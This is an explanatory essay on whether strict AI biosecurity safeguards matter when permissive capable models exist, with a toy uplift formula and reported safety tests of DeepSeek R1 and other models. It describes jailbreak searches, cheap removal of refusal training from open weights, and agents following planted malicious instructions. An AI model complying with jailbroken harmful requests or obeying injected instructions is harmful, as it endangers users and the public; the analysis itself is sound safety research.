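# The least-safeguarded capable AI model and the weakest-link argument about biological misuse

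## Biological uplift, AI safeguards and the people they are meant to stop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain enough biological knowledge to explain gene editing to schoolchildren and help graduate students work out why an experiment failed. A small part of this knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, so developers train and equip their models to refuse some questions. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, published in July 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, compared 52 models from ten developers on a set of hazardous questions. The share of questions refused ranged from fewer than one in ten to almost all, depending on the model.

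If one AI model refuses to answer a dangerous biology question, the person asking can try another, which may answer it. According to the weakest-link argument, the first model's refusal then achieves little, because the help a persistent person can get depends on the most permissive capable model they can reach. A permissive model is one that gives hazardous help when asked, or that someone can easily modify or prompt to do so. How far the argument holds depends a lot on how useful the help is and who is asking.

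### Uplift and its baseline

Biological uplift is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to carry out a harmful biological task, compared with having only the internet and books. A model that repeats a fact from a standard textbook gives no uplift, even if the fact is alarming, because the reader could have found it anyway. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues similarly ask whether novices perform better with a language model than with internet-only resources, in a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The biologist Steph Guerra uses a wider definition in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy research organisation RAND. She includes the lowering of technical, operational or motivational barriers, so a model that encouraged a wavering person would also give uplift.

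How much a new model appears to help depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a laboratory task with the internet and books, a 25% chance with the help of an existing model, and a 27% chance with a new one. A developer could honestly quote the new model's uplift of 17 percentage points over the internet and books, or its 2-point gain over the existing model. Only the 2-point gain counts toward marginal risk, meaning the risk the new model adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.

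Developers have chosen different baselines. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out the capability levels at which six member firms said, as of May 2025, that they would examine a model further or strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. Amazon named no year and compared its models with other publicly available research or tools, which seems to include any permissive model that someone else has already released. The Forum warns that if the baseline moves, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute level of ability climbs. It also concedes that a fixed year may be too rigid as circumstances change, and it leaves the question open.

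The firms also have not settled how much uplift is too much. They set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and in practice each developer decides what the word covers. Developers still have to rely on judgement because controlled trials with novices are slow and expensive and have given mixed results.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with misuse. In a separate brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes measures inside the model, in the service around it, and in society at large, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

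Developers can build safeguards into the model itself, starting with the training data. If they filter out hazardous papers, the model doesn't learn from them directly, but the same papers may also teach it about vaccines, and a model can sometimes infer what is missing from what remains. Training the model to refuse is much more common. The developer trains it to imitate example exchanges, including some in which the right response is to decline. People then compare alternative answers, and their preferences become a reward signal for further training. Some firms have another AI system do part of the grading, using a written set of principles. The resulting model tends to decline hazardous requests, but it still has the knowledge. The Forum considers this a basic limitation of refusal training, which changes behaviour at the surface and can be reversed by more training.

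The next layer is the classifier, a separate program that reads what goes into the model and what comes out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Staff sorted possible uses into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but were close to the threats of concern. They then generated artificial examples of all three and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only content about biological weapons. They inevitably block some innocent questions too. Anthropic's expert advisers thought that most of the danger lay in help with long processes over repeated conversations, so the firm did not design the classifiers to withhold single facts that anyone can look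 up. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind SecureBio's test, records equivalent protections on the later Claude Opus 4.8.

A classifier has to keep pace with the conversation, but Anthropic can monitor past interactions with slower, more accurate systems, within the limits it sets for privacy and data retention. This monitoring comes too late to stop an answer, but Anthropic can use it to measure how often the classifiers fail and to help repair them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer who follows one account over time may also notice a pattern that no single question would reveal, and the developer can then ban the account. Anthropic also pays outside testers to report ways around its classifiers, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery.

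All of this gets in the way of legitimate scientists, some of whom need exactly the knowledge that a developer wants to keep from everyone else. Vetted access is the usual answer. Marshall and colleagues propose three tiers:

- a narrow band of the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to all general users;
- research knowledge with notable potential for misuse, open to verified researchers;
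- ordinary biology, including harmless questions that merely sound risky, which models should always answer.

Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifier actions if it has an established relationship with the firm and passes checks on its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on. In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme to help developers it trusts build defences against pandemics.

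These layers differ in whether they stay with the model when someone else runs it, which matters a great deal for the weakest-link argument. The effects of data filtering and trained refusal are part of the model, so they go wherever it goes. Classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetted access rely on software and staff outside the model, so they work only if the developer, or a host that cooperates with it, runs the model and can inspect every question. A developer cannot ban people from using a model that runs on their own computers.

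Developers can also change the safeguards around a model without releasing a new model. While SecureBio was preparing its results, Google added refusals to the Gemini 3.1 Pro API, and the model's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30%. A refusal rate is therefore the share of test requests that a model, as served on a given day, declines to answer in substance.

### Closed models, open-weight models and the hosts in between

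What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very large file of numbers. With a closed model, the file stays on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers send questions and receive answers. This makes every layer of safeguards described above available. Safeguards can also stay in place when another company's cloud serves the model. Anthropic applies the same real-time classifiers and access controls there, although the monitoring differs in some technical details. A thief who ran a stolen copy privately would avoid the classifiers and the monitoring, which is why Anthropic pairs its measures against misuse with security controls against the theft of weights.

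An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run privately and change. In an interview with RAND, Guerra calls such models a central part of the AI ecosystem. They support open research and let organisations run their own systems without relying on a third party. But once the weights are released, the developer can no longer enforce safety controls. The model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but Guerra's team found this training trivial and cheap to remove.

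Many people use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them, an arrangement that falls between open and closed access. The host can add classifiers, keep records and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, or do none of these. If the host is strict, a customer can look for another or run the same model privately. Some closed models also fall in between, because their developers let customers train them further through an online service. The Frontier Model Forum warns that refusal training may hold up less well there too.

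### Who might ask, and whom a refusal stops

People who ask AI models hazardous questions differ in skill, resources and persistence. The categories below are rough, and a person can move between them.

| Person | Skill in biology | Resources | Response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curious | Any | Irrelevant, as they intend no harm | Shrugs, or rephrases out of interest |
| The impulsive | Usually little | Few | May well give up |
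| The determined novice | Little or basic | Some money, months of time | Looks for a way round |
| The trained scientist | High | Perhaps a laboratory | Relies on own knowledge, or looks for a way round |
| The state programme | High, in teams | Laboratories, staff, money | Has little need of a public chatbot |

For the weakest-link argument, a determined user is anyone, novice or scientist, who wants to cause harm and will spend time, money and effort to get around a refusal.

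Attackers' lack of skill has so far been a real protection against biological attacks. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observes that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried to mount such attacks, with limited success because the work is intrinsically complex. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports a similar point made in October 2026 by Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5. He said that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get. He worried that people of fairly low sophistication might become more capable if AI safeguards did not work as intended, but added that this had not yet happened.

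Developers have designed their safeguards mainly to stop people with limited skills and resources. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach a higher risk level, Fortune (2025) reported that the concern was "novice uplift", meaning that the models could help people with limited scientific knowledge obtain dangerous weapons. In a February 2026 look back at its safety policy, Anthropic described its standard for chemical and biological weapons as mainly about attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise. Some firms also set thresholds for help to experts or state programmes, but the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on low-skilled actors. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not by themselves slow a sophisticated state. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*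 names Russia and North Korea as states with active offensive biological weapons programmes.

Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, says that experts see organisations that already have the resources to develop biological weapons as a more immediate risk than novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says in the article that AI amplifies such organisations' existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. The article also says that Anthropic reported five cases in September 2026 in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Intent is hard to judge in such cases because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. One reason to still aim safeguards at novices is that they depend most on the model and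 so lose the most help when it refuses.

But Anthropic based its threshold on an attacker who starts with no specialised expertise and has funding and up to a year to spend, which is enough time to try a second model.

### From an answer to an attack

A would-be attacker needs much more than a chatbot's answer to make a weapon. Guerra told RAND that the attacker would still have to obtain materials; design, build and test the agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. The experts Anthropic consulted described the work as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. Information alone may not provide access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum treats its novice threshold as a signal for further assessment or stronger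 safeguards.

The length of the path to a biological weapon affects the weakest-link argument. It makes a single leaked answer less alarming than it sounds and leaves room for defences that don't involve AI models. RAND's four-part strategy is to manage access to information, keep materials from the wrong people, detect misuse early, and respond to an attack and trace its source. Model safeguards belong mainly to the first part. But a novice facing months of failed steps would want help throughout, so a model that keeps answering is worth far more to them than one that leaks a single answer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build many of the stricter models, accepts that its members' technical safeguards may eventually become obsolete if other developers train similarly capable models without safeguards.

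## The argument that the most permissive capable model sets the risk

If other developers' choices can make safeguards obsolete, a strict firm may wonder what its own refusals achieve. Suppose a determined user asks the firm's model for hazardous help and the model refuses. According to the weakest-link argument, the refusal makes no difference if four things are true:

1. The user can reach another model that will give the help.
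2. That model is capable enough for the task.
3. The user can switch to it cheaply.
4. The safeguard's only benefit is that it withholds help from this user.

If a firm's model refuses a user who then gets the same help elsewhere with almost no extra effort, the refusal makes nobody safer. Applying this reasoning to every refusal the firm's model makes leads to the futility claim, that strict safeguards at one firm achieve nothing while a permissive capable model exists.

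The argument seems valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Evidence can at least narrow down how permissive and capable the other model is and how easily the user can reach it, all of which are matters of degree. The premise that a safeguard has only one benefit is harder to test, because it rules out other benefits by assumption. A firm that notices the attempt, closes the account and alerts the police has done something useful even if the user soon finds another model.

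People who raise this problem usually don't call safeguards futile. Marshall and colleagues describe "model shopping", in which a malicious person only has to find the most capable model with the most permissive policy for their question. This takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. They conclude that one model's refusals give incomplete protection, and that a 96% refusal rate matters far less if a comparably capable model that refuses 6% of the time is easy to reach. SecureBio writes more bluntly that the strongest safeguards "offer little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. This still allows for some security, and the stronger claim that safeguards offer none requires all four premises to hold in full.

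### Permissive models that are not capable, and capable models that are not permissive

The argument depends on a single model being both permissive and capable, and plenty of models are only one of these. SecureBio found that many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller. Anthropic has concentrated its strongest protections in its most capable models, so those models refuse more than its others do.

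A refusal test can't show whether a permissive model is also capable. Marshall and colleagues counted an answer as substantive if it contained what the question asked for, even if the answer was incomplete or came with warnings, and they did not grade its accuracy. A model that answered every question and got half of them wrong would therefore score the same as one that got them all right. A novice would probably struggle to tell which answers were wrong, and might lose months to a confidently stated error. For this reason, the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on access to information and warn against reading them as a measure of uplift.

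Whether a model is capable enough also depends on the task. Almost any recent model can explain a textbook chapter, but far fewer can help a beginner work out why a long procedure keeps failing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, emphasises "bottleneck capabilities". These are the abilities whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a given harm can happen. A permissive model that is good at everything except the bottleneck step isn't capable in the sense the argument requires.

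The least-safeguarded capable model may differ by task and by person, since a trained scientist may only need help with one narrow problem. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open-weight models by what a well-resourced person could get out of them after further training, because both their refusal behavior and their abilities can change after release.

### A formula for the help that remains

A formula makes it easier to see how the premises work together. For one user and one task, let U be the uplift that the user can get from AI:

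U = max(b, max over models of (p × c − s)) − b

Here b is the baseline, or how far the user would get with the internet and books alone. For each model, c is how far the user would get with its full help, p is the chance that it gives that help, and s is the burden of switching to it, including time, money, effort and the risk of exposure. All of these except p are on the same scale, say from 0 to 100. The burden s excludes any loss of quality from moving to a worse model, because c already accounts for it.

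The inner maximum selects the model that leaves the user best off after costs. The outer maximum covers the case where the user does better without AI. Subtracting b leaves only what AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same order on a larger scale, estimating risk instead of one person's progress. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add.

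The value of a safeguard is the fall in U that it causes. The following example uses invented numbers for three models and a user whose baseline is 20. Model A comes from a strict firm and is the best of the three, with c = 80. The user already has an account there, so s = 0. Model A always helps without safeguards (p = 1) and helps 5% of the time with them (p = 0.05). Model B is permissive and somewhat weaker, with c = 60 and s = 10. Model C is an older permissive model with c = 35 and s = 10.

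| Situation | Net help from A | Net help from B | Net help from C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model has safeguards | 80 | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Only A has safeguards | 4 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Only A has safeguards, and B is nearly as good (c = 78) | 4 | 68 | 25 | 48 |
| A and B both have safeguards (p = 0.05, with B back at c = 60) | 4 | −7 | 25 | 5 |
| Only A has safeguards, and B and C each cost the user 50 to reach | 4 | 10 | −15 | 0 |

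When A's developer adds safeguards, the user moves to B and U falls from 60 to 30, so the safeguards are worth 30 even though a permissive model is available throughout. Of that 30, 20 comes from B being a worse model and 10 from the difficulty of switching. If B is nearly as good as A, with c = 78, the safeguards are worth only 12, and 10 of that comes from the difficulty of switching. More generally, if B is the user's next-best option and always helps, safeguards on A are worth the capability gap plus the extra difficulty of reaching B. On this simple scale, the futility claim is strictly true only if both are zero.

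The older model, C, starts to matter once A and B both have safeguards. Marshall and colleagues argue that when all frontier models reliably refuse some category of question, an adversary gains nothing by trying more of them. This is true of the frontier models, but in the example C is still more useful than the internet and books, so U is 5. That is small compared with 60, but if C has open weights, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

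In the last row, B and C need no safeguards because the effort of using either is set at 50, which outweighs the uplift. The row could also describe a different user with the same three models. An impulsive user who would never install unfamiliar software might put the effort at 50, while a patient one puts it at 10. When A refuses, the patient user still gets 30 points of uplift and the impulsive one gets none.

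### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes the user picks one model and sticks with it. Most people would try A first, since they lose nothing by doing so, and turn to B only if A refused. Suppose A's safeguards were much weaker, so that it still helped 60% of the time. The formula would still give a U of 30, because A's net help of 48 is below B's 50. But a user who tried A first would get 80 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise, an average of 68, which makes U 48. With the strict safeguards, the same approach gives an average of 51.5 and a U of 31.5. The strictness of A's safeguards therefore still matters, even when B is available.

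A single value of p is also crude for a project that takes months and involves hundreds of questions. A model might answer nearly all of them but refuse at the bottleneck, in which case its average refusal rate would be a poor measure of its usefulness. The formula also doesn't account for users combining several models. This may not matter much for an attacker who wants answers of any quality to separate questions. In Marshall and colleagues' test, the most permissive model alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and combining it with others raised the total only to 388.

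A more serious problem is that harm may not rise steadily with help. Suppose a project fails unless the user reaches 65. With B at its original strength, a user who loses access to A reaches only 50, so A's safeguards prevent the attack. With the stronger B, the user reaches 68 and succeeds, so A's safeguards don't prevent the attack, even though they still lower U by 12. If harm works like this, a modest capability gap could determine whether one firm's safeguards prevent an attack, depending on where the threshold lies. Nobody knows where the threshold is for a real biological attack, and it surely varies with the agent and the attacker.

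### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Economists give the phrase "weakest link" a precise meaning. A public good, such as flood protection, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice.

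Suppose some villagers pay into a fund to drain a marsh. Each pound does as much good as any other, so only the total matters, and the summation rule applies. But if each villager builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so the village's safety depends on whoever built that stretch. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the highest contribution counts. For example, if several villagers look for a cure for the same disease, everyone uses the best one that anybody finds.

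Someone seeking hazardous help is in a best-shot position, because only the most helpful model they can reach matters, however many others refuse. Everyone else is in a weakest-link position, like a village behind a sea wall, because the model with the weakest safeguards sets their level of protection. These two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose a model's protection is s − p × c, where s is the effort needed to reach it and p × c is the help it can be expected to give. Its net help is then p × c − s, so the model with the least protection always gives the most net help.

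On this measure, the weakest link depends on capability as well as safeguards, so it need not be the model that refuses least. In the first row of the example, no model has safeguards, and the weakest link is A, the strict firm's model, because it is the most capable. When the firm adds safeguards to A, the user's best option becomes B, and the weakest link is stronger than before. People who treat the "most permissive model" as fixed can miss this change. The existence of a worse permissive model does not make safeguards on the best model pointless, since without them the best model would be the attacker's first choice.

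The argument is stronger when applied to further tightening of A's safeguards. Once A helps only 5% of the time, cutting this to 1% barely changes anything for the user, who will nearly always end up with B. Safeguards on B would lower U by another 25 points. If A had no safeguards, the same safeguards on B would not lower U at all, because the user would use A. The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on what every other developer has done, and a firm can't calculate it from its own refusal rate.

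Real cases may also be less extreme than the pure weakest-link rule. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the ends of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which lower contributions count for more but the lowest doesn't alone determine the outcome. Biological safeguards probably work this way across many users. Suppose half of them put the cost of switching at 10 and the other half at 50. Safeguards on A alone would then cut the average U from 60 to 15, although a determined user could still get considerable help from B. The rule can also affect behaviour. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted less free riding under the weakest-link rule than under the others and found it in experiments.

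### Marginal risk is a measurement

The weakest-link argument overlaps with the idea of marginal risk, and people often conflate the two. Marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or existing technology, such as web search. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness this way existed by January 2025.

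Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst should:

- name the threat and the people behind it;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the defences that already exist;
- look for evidence of added risk;
- ask how easily defenders could respond;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps in early 2024, they found the analysis incomplete in six. In their biology example, open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and researchers who leave out that comparison may reach completely different conclusions about the danger. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens any reassurance readers took from the result, but the comparison is still needed. Tse and colleagues still find that most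 evaluations fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

Marginal risk can be large or small, but the weakest-link argument assumes it is close to zero and concludes that safeguards are pointless. Someone can therefore accept marginal risk as the right measure and still reject that conclusion. In the example, if B and C are already available and a firm releases A with no safeguards, U rises from 30 to 60. The marginal risk of releasing A this way is 30, and safeguards on A would lower U by the same amount. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But A is considerably better than B, so that reasoning does not justify releasing A without safeguards.

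Developers can choose their baseline when they measure marginal risk, but the weakest-link argument requires what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It requires this baseline because a user refused by one model can turn to another.

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about moving baselines applies here. Suppose AI initially adds nothing to the user's 20, and eight developers then release permissive models one after another, with c rising from 25 to 60 in steps of 5 and no switching costs. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 5, but by the end U is 40. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns specifically against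 justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the last. If the comparison proves wrong, a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot effectively withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

Firms can draw the wrong conclusion from the same baseline even when no model is improving. Suppose A and B are identical, with c = 80, no switching cost and no safeguards, so U is 60. If one developer adds safeguards, the user switches to the other model and U stays at 60, so each developer can correctly calculate that its own safeguards would not lower U. But if both add them, U falls to 5, so the futility claim is false for the two firms together.

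According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks already allow them to reduce their own mitigations if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. If both firms in the example reasoned this way, neither would add safeguards, and the user would keep 55 points of uplift that the firms could have removed by acting together.

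## What was reported about DeepSeek R1

People often cite DeepSeek R1 as an example of a weak link in AI safeguards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that R1 rattled the stock market because it suggested that American AI companies might not have the advantages people supposed. By 5 February, researchers at Cisco and the head of Anthropic had each said publicly that a DeepSeek model blocked nothing in their tests.

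### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

The best-known claim came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), an episode of Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk. Amodei said that Anthropic's national security tests check, among other things, whether an AI model can generate information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against producing this information.

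Moments later Amodei added that he didn't think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. People who repeat the claim often leave this out, which changes its meaning a good deal. He was describing a model that didn't refuse, but he did not think its answers would enable anyone to build a weapon.

Amodei gave no score and didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, adds that neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek answered TechCrunch's requests for comment. In a filing to the White House a month later, Anthropic named R1 and made the slightly weaker claim that it had answered "most" questions about biological weaponisation, even when the wording made the malicious intent clear.

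In September 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, reported test results in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Questions for the Record*, 2025). Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation, all rated "concerning" by specialists, to R1-0528, a revision of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

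R1-0528 refused 17% of the questions and the Claude models refused about half. The difference is real, but smaller than the public discussion suggested. Representative Haley Stevens, whose question Clark was answering, had written that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark didn't name the two Claude models or say whether Anthropic's classifiers were running during the test, which could matter a lot if one of them was Claude Opus 4. He also didn't publish the questions. There were only 24, so each refusal changes a model's rate by about 4 percentage points.

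Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was promoting tighter export controls, which it requested in the White House filing. Amodei described DeepSeek to Schneider as a new competitor and spent much of the interview arguing that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all relied on "the specter of DeepSeek". The Decoder reports that OpenAI's filing concentrated on political and economic threats, such as the Chinese government compelling DeepSeek to cause harm.

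These interests are a reason for someone else to repeat the test. They also make one part of Anthropic's account more believable, because calling R1 dangerous would have suited the firm and it repeatedly declined to. Anthropic told the White House that R1 had no direct capabilities relevant to national security, and Clark wrote that the R1 models would not create materially new risks. Even these statements weren't wholly disinterested, since Clark also argued that a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back and that export controls had worsened it.

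### A permissive model that trailed in biology

In the formula for remaining help, Anthropic was reporting a high p and a low c. R1 would very probably help, but its help wouldn't have taken a user much further than other sources. Clark said that in Anthropic's tests, R1 was competitive with American models at mathematics but behind them on general reasoning and scientific understanding. He estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. R1-0528 was about six months behind in most of the areas Anthropic assessed, and it did about as well as the original R1 on the firm's biodefence tests.

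Anthropic was more worried about its own model's abilities than R1's. It wrote in the White House filing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. If Anthropic judged both models correctly, then in early 2025 the firm with stricter safeguards also had the more capable model. In that case, a user whom Claude refused could have got answers from R1, but less useful ones, so Claude's safeguards provided some protection even though R1 was free to download.

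Amodei told Schneider that the security difference between open and closed models was overblown for some purposes, and that a model's power mattered most. He said a model that isn't very powerful is "not concerning either way". This supports the second premise of the weakest-link argument, that the permissive model must also be capable enough. By Anthropic's account, R1 did not meet that condition.

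### Cisco's comparison with other models

On 31 January 2025, a few days before the podcast, the networking and security company Cisco published a test it had run with the University of Pennsylvania. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated program to search for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer something it would normally refuse, and measured the share of requests for which the program succeeded against each model. They detected refusals with software and verified the jailbreaks by hand.

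Trade publications such as SecurityWeek and Capacity reported some of the results. Five of the models in Cisco's chart scored as follows:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

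Singer and colleagues, whose assessment cost Cisco less than $50, called R1's result alarming and wrote that it contrasted starkly with other leading models. That is fair for o1-preview, but R1 failed on only two more requests than Llama 3.1 405B and seven more than GPT-4o. CX Today noted at the time that the gap was not considerable. On this evidence, R1, Llama and GPT-4o were all permissive models, and Llama had been free to download for six months before R1 appeared.

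Some of R1's reputation comes from a misreading of these figures. CSIS wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts, but it had blocked 14%, and the other 86% got through. The error made R1 look far worse than the most popular American model of the time, when the two had performed quite similarly. CSIS went on to recommend that the US government ban DeepSeek.

The comparison shows even less about biology. One of HarmBench's seven categories covers chemical and biological requests, and R1, Llama and GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly on it. The sample was also too small to separate them. Fifty requests across seven categories average about seven per category, so one more successful attack would raise a model's score in a category by around 14 percentage points. Cisco's test, like SecureBio's, measured whether the models complied, not how good their answers were.

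Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged R1's safety mechanisms. They didn't test this by comparing training methods, and it's at least as plausible that DeepSeek put little effort into safety. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since the researchers recommended that companies buy separate guardrails for their AI systems and Cisco sells some. In February, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), a mostly academic team with two members from Cisco's research arm, tested R1 with established safety benchmarks and attacks. They reached a broadly similar view, concluding that R1 needed more safety work.

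### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, published a larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks.

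In the test most relevant to the weakest-link argument, CAISI's staff made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. It was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 (versions that carry out tasks on a computer) were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. That is a serious weakness, but it mainly endangers the person using the agent, and the test didn't measure whether R1 would help a user who wants to hurt other people.

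The gap of 86 percentage points is far larger than the 14 points between R1 and GPT-4o in Cisco's test. One possible reason is that GPT-5 and Opus 4 were newer than the American models Cisco used, and their developers may have trained them to resist more attacks. Another is that CAISI's figure is for one common technique, which developers could easily have prepared for, while Cisco's program kept searching until it found an attack that worked or stopped. A determined user would also keep searching, so CAISI's 8% probably understates what such a person could have got from the American models.

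*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives phishing and malware as examples of the harmful requests behind CAISI's 94% figure. The figure doesn't measure compliance with biological requests, though it is reasonable to guess that a model that complies with nearly all other harmful requests would comply with those too.

CAISI presented the work as a contest between countries. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs adversary AI". He said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Alongside the security tests, CAISI counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The choice of models matters more than the rhetoric, because the comparison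 left out Llama, the American model that had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Someone looking for the least-safeguarded capable model would want to include every permissive model, wherever its developer is based.

CAISI's evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which gives some sense of R1's reach. It also found that DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, still trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

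### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek's closest thing to a reply was a study of R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, with a safety report in the supplement. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek found that its models did slightly better than OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks. These findings are compatible with Cisco's results, since a model can refuse a plainly worded request and still comply when jailbroken. They are harder to reconcile with Amodei's statement that DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all, although he was speaking only about biological weapons and DeepSeek's tests covered unsafe content in general.

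The safety report also shows that R1's behaviour depended on where a person used it. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without a set of external filters called a "risk control system". *Chapter 11 of DeepSeek-R1*, an unofficial summary of the paper, reports that more than 20% of responses were unsafe without the filters and about 8.5% with them. Under jailbreak attacks R1 rejected 87.3% of requests, compared with 79.8% for o1, and the summary attributes both rates to heavy reliance on risk control. Jailbreaks made every model in the test less safe, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

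CAISI got a very different result: R1-0528 complied 94% of the time under a jailbreak. DeepSeek and CAISI used different requests and attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filters weren't applied. A determined user can download the same weights, so the results without filters are more relevant to that user.

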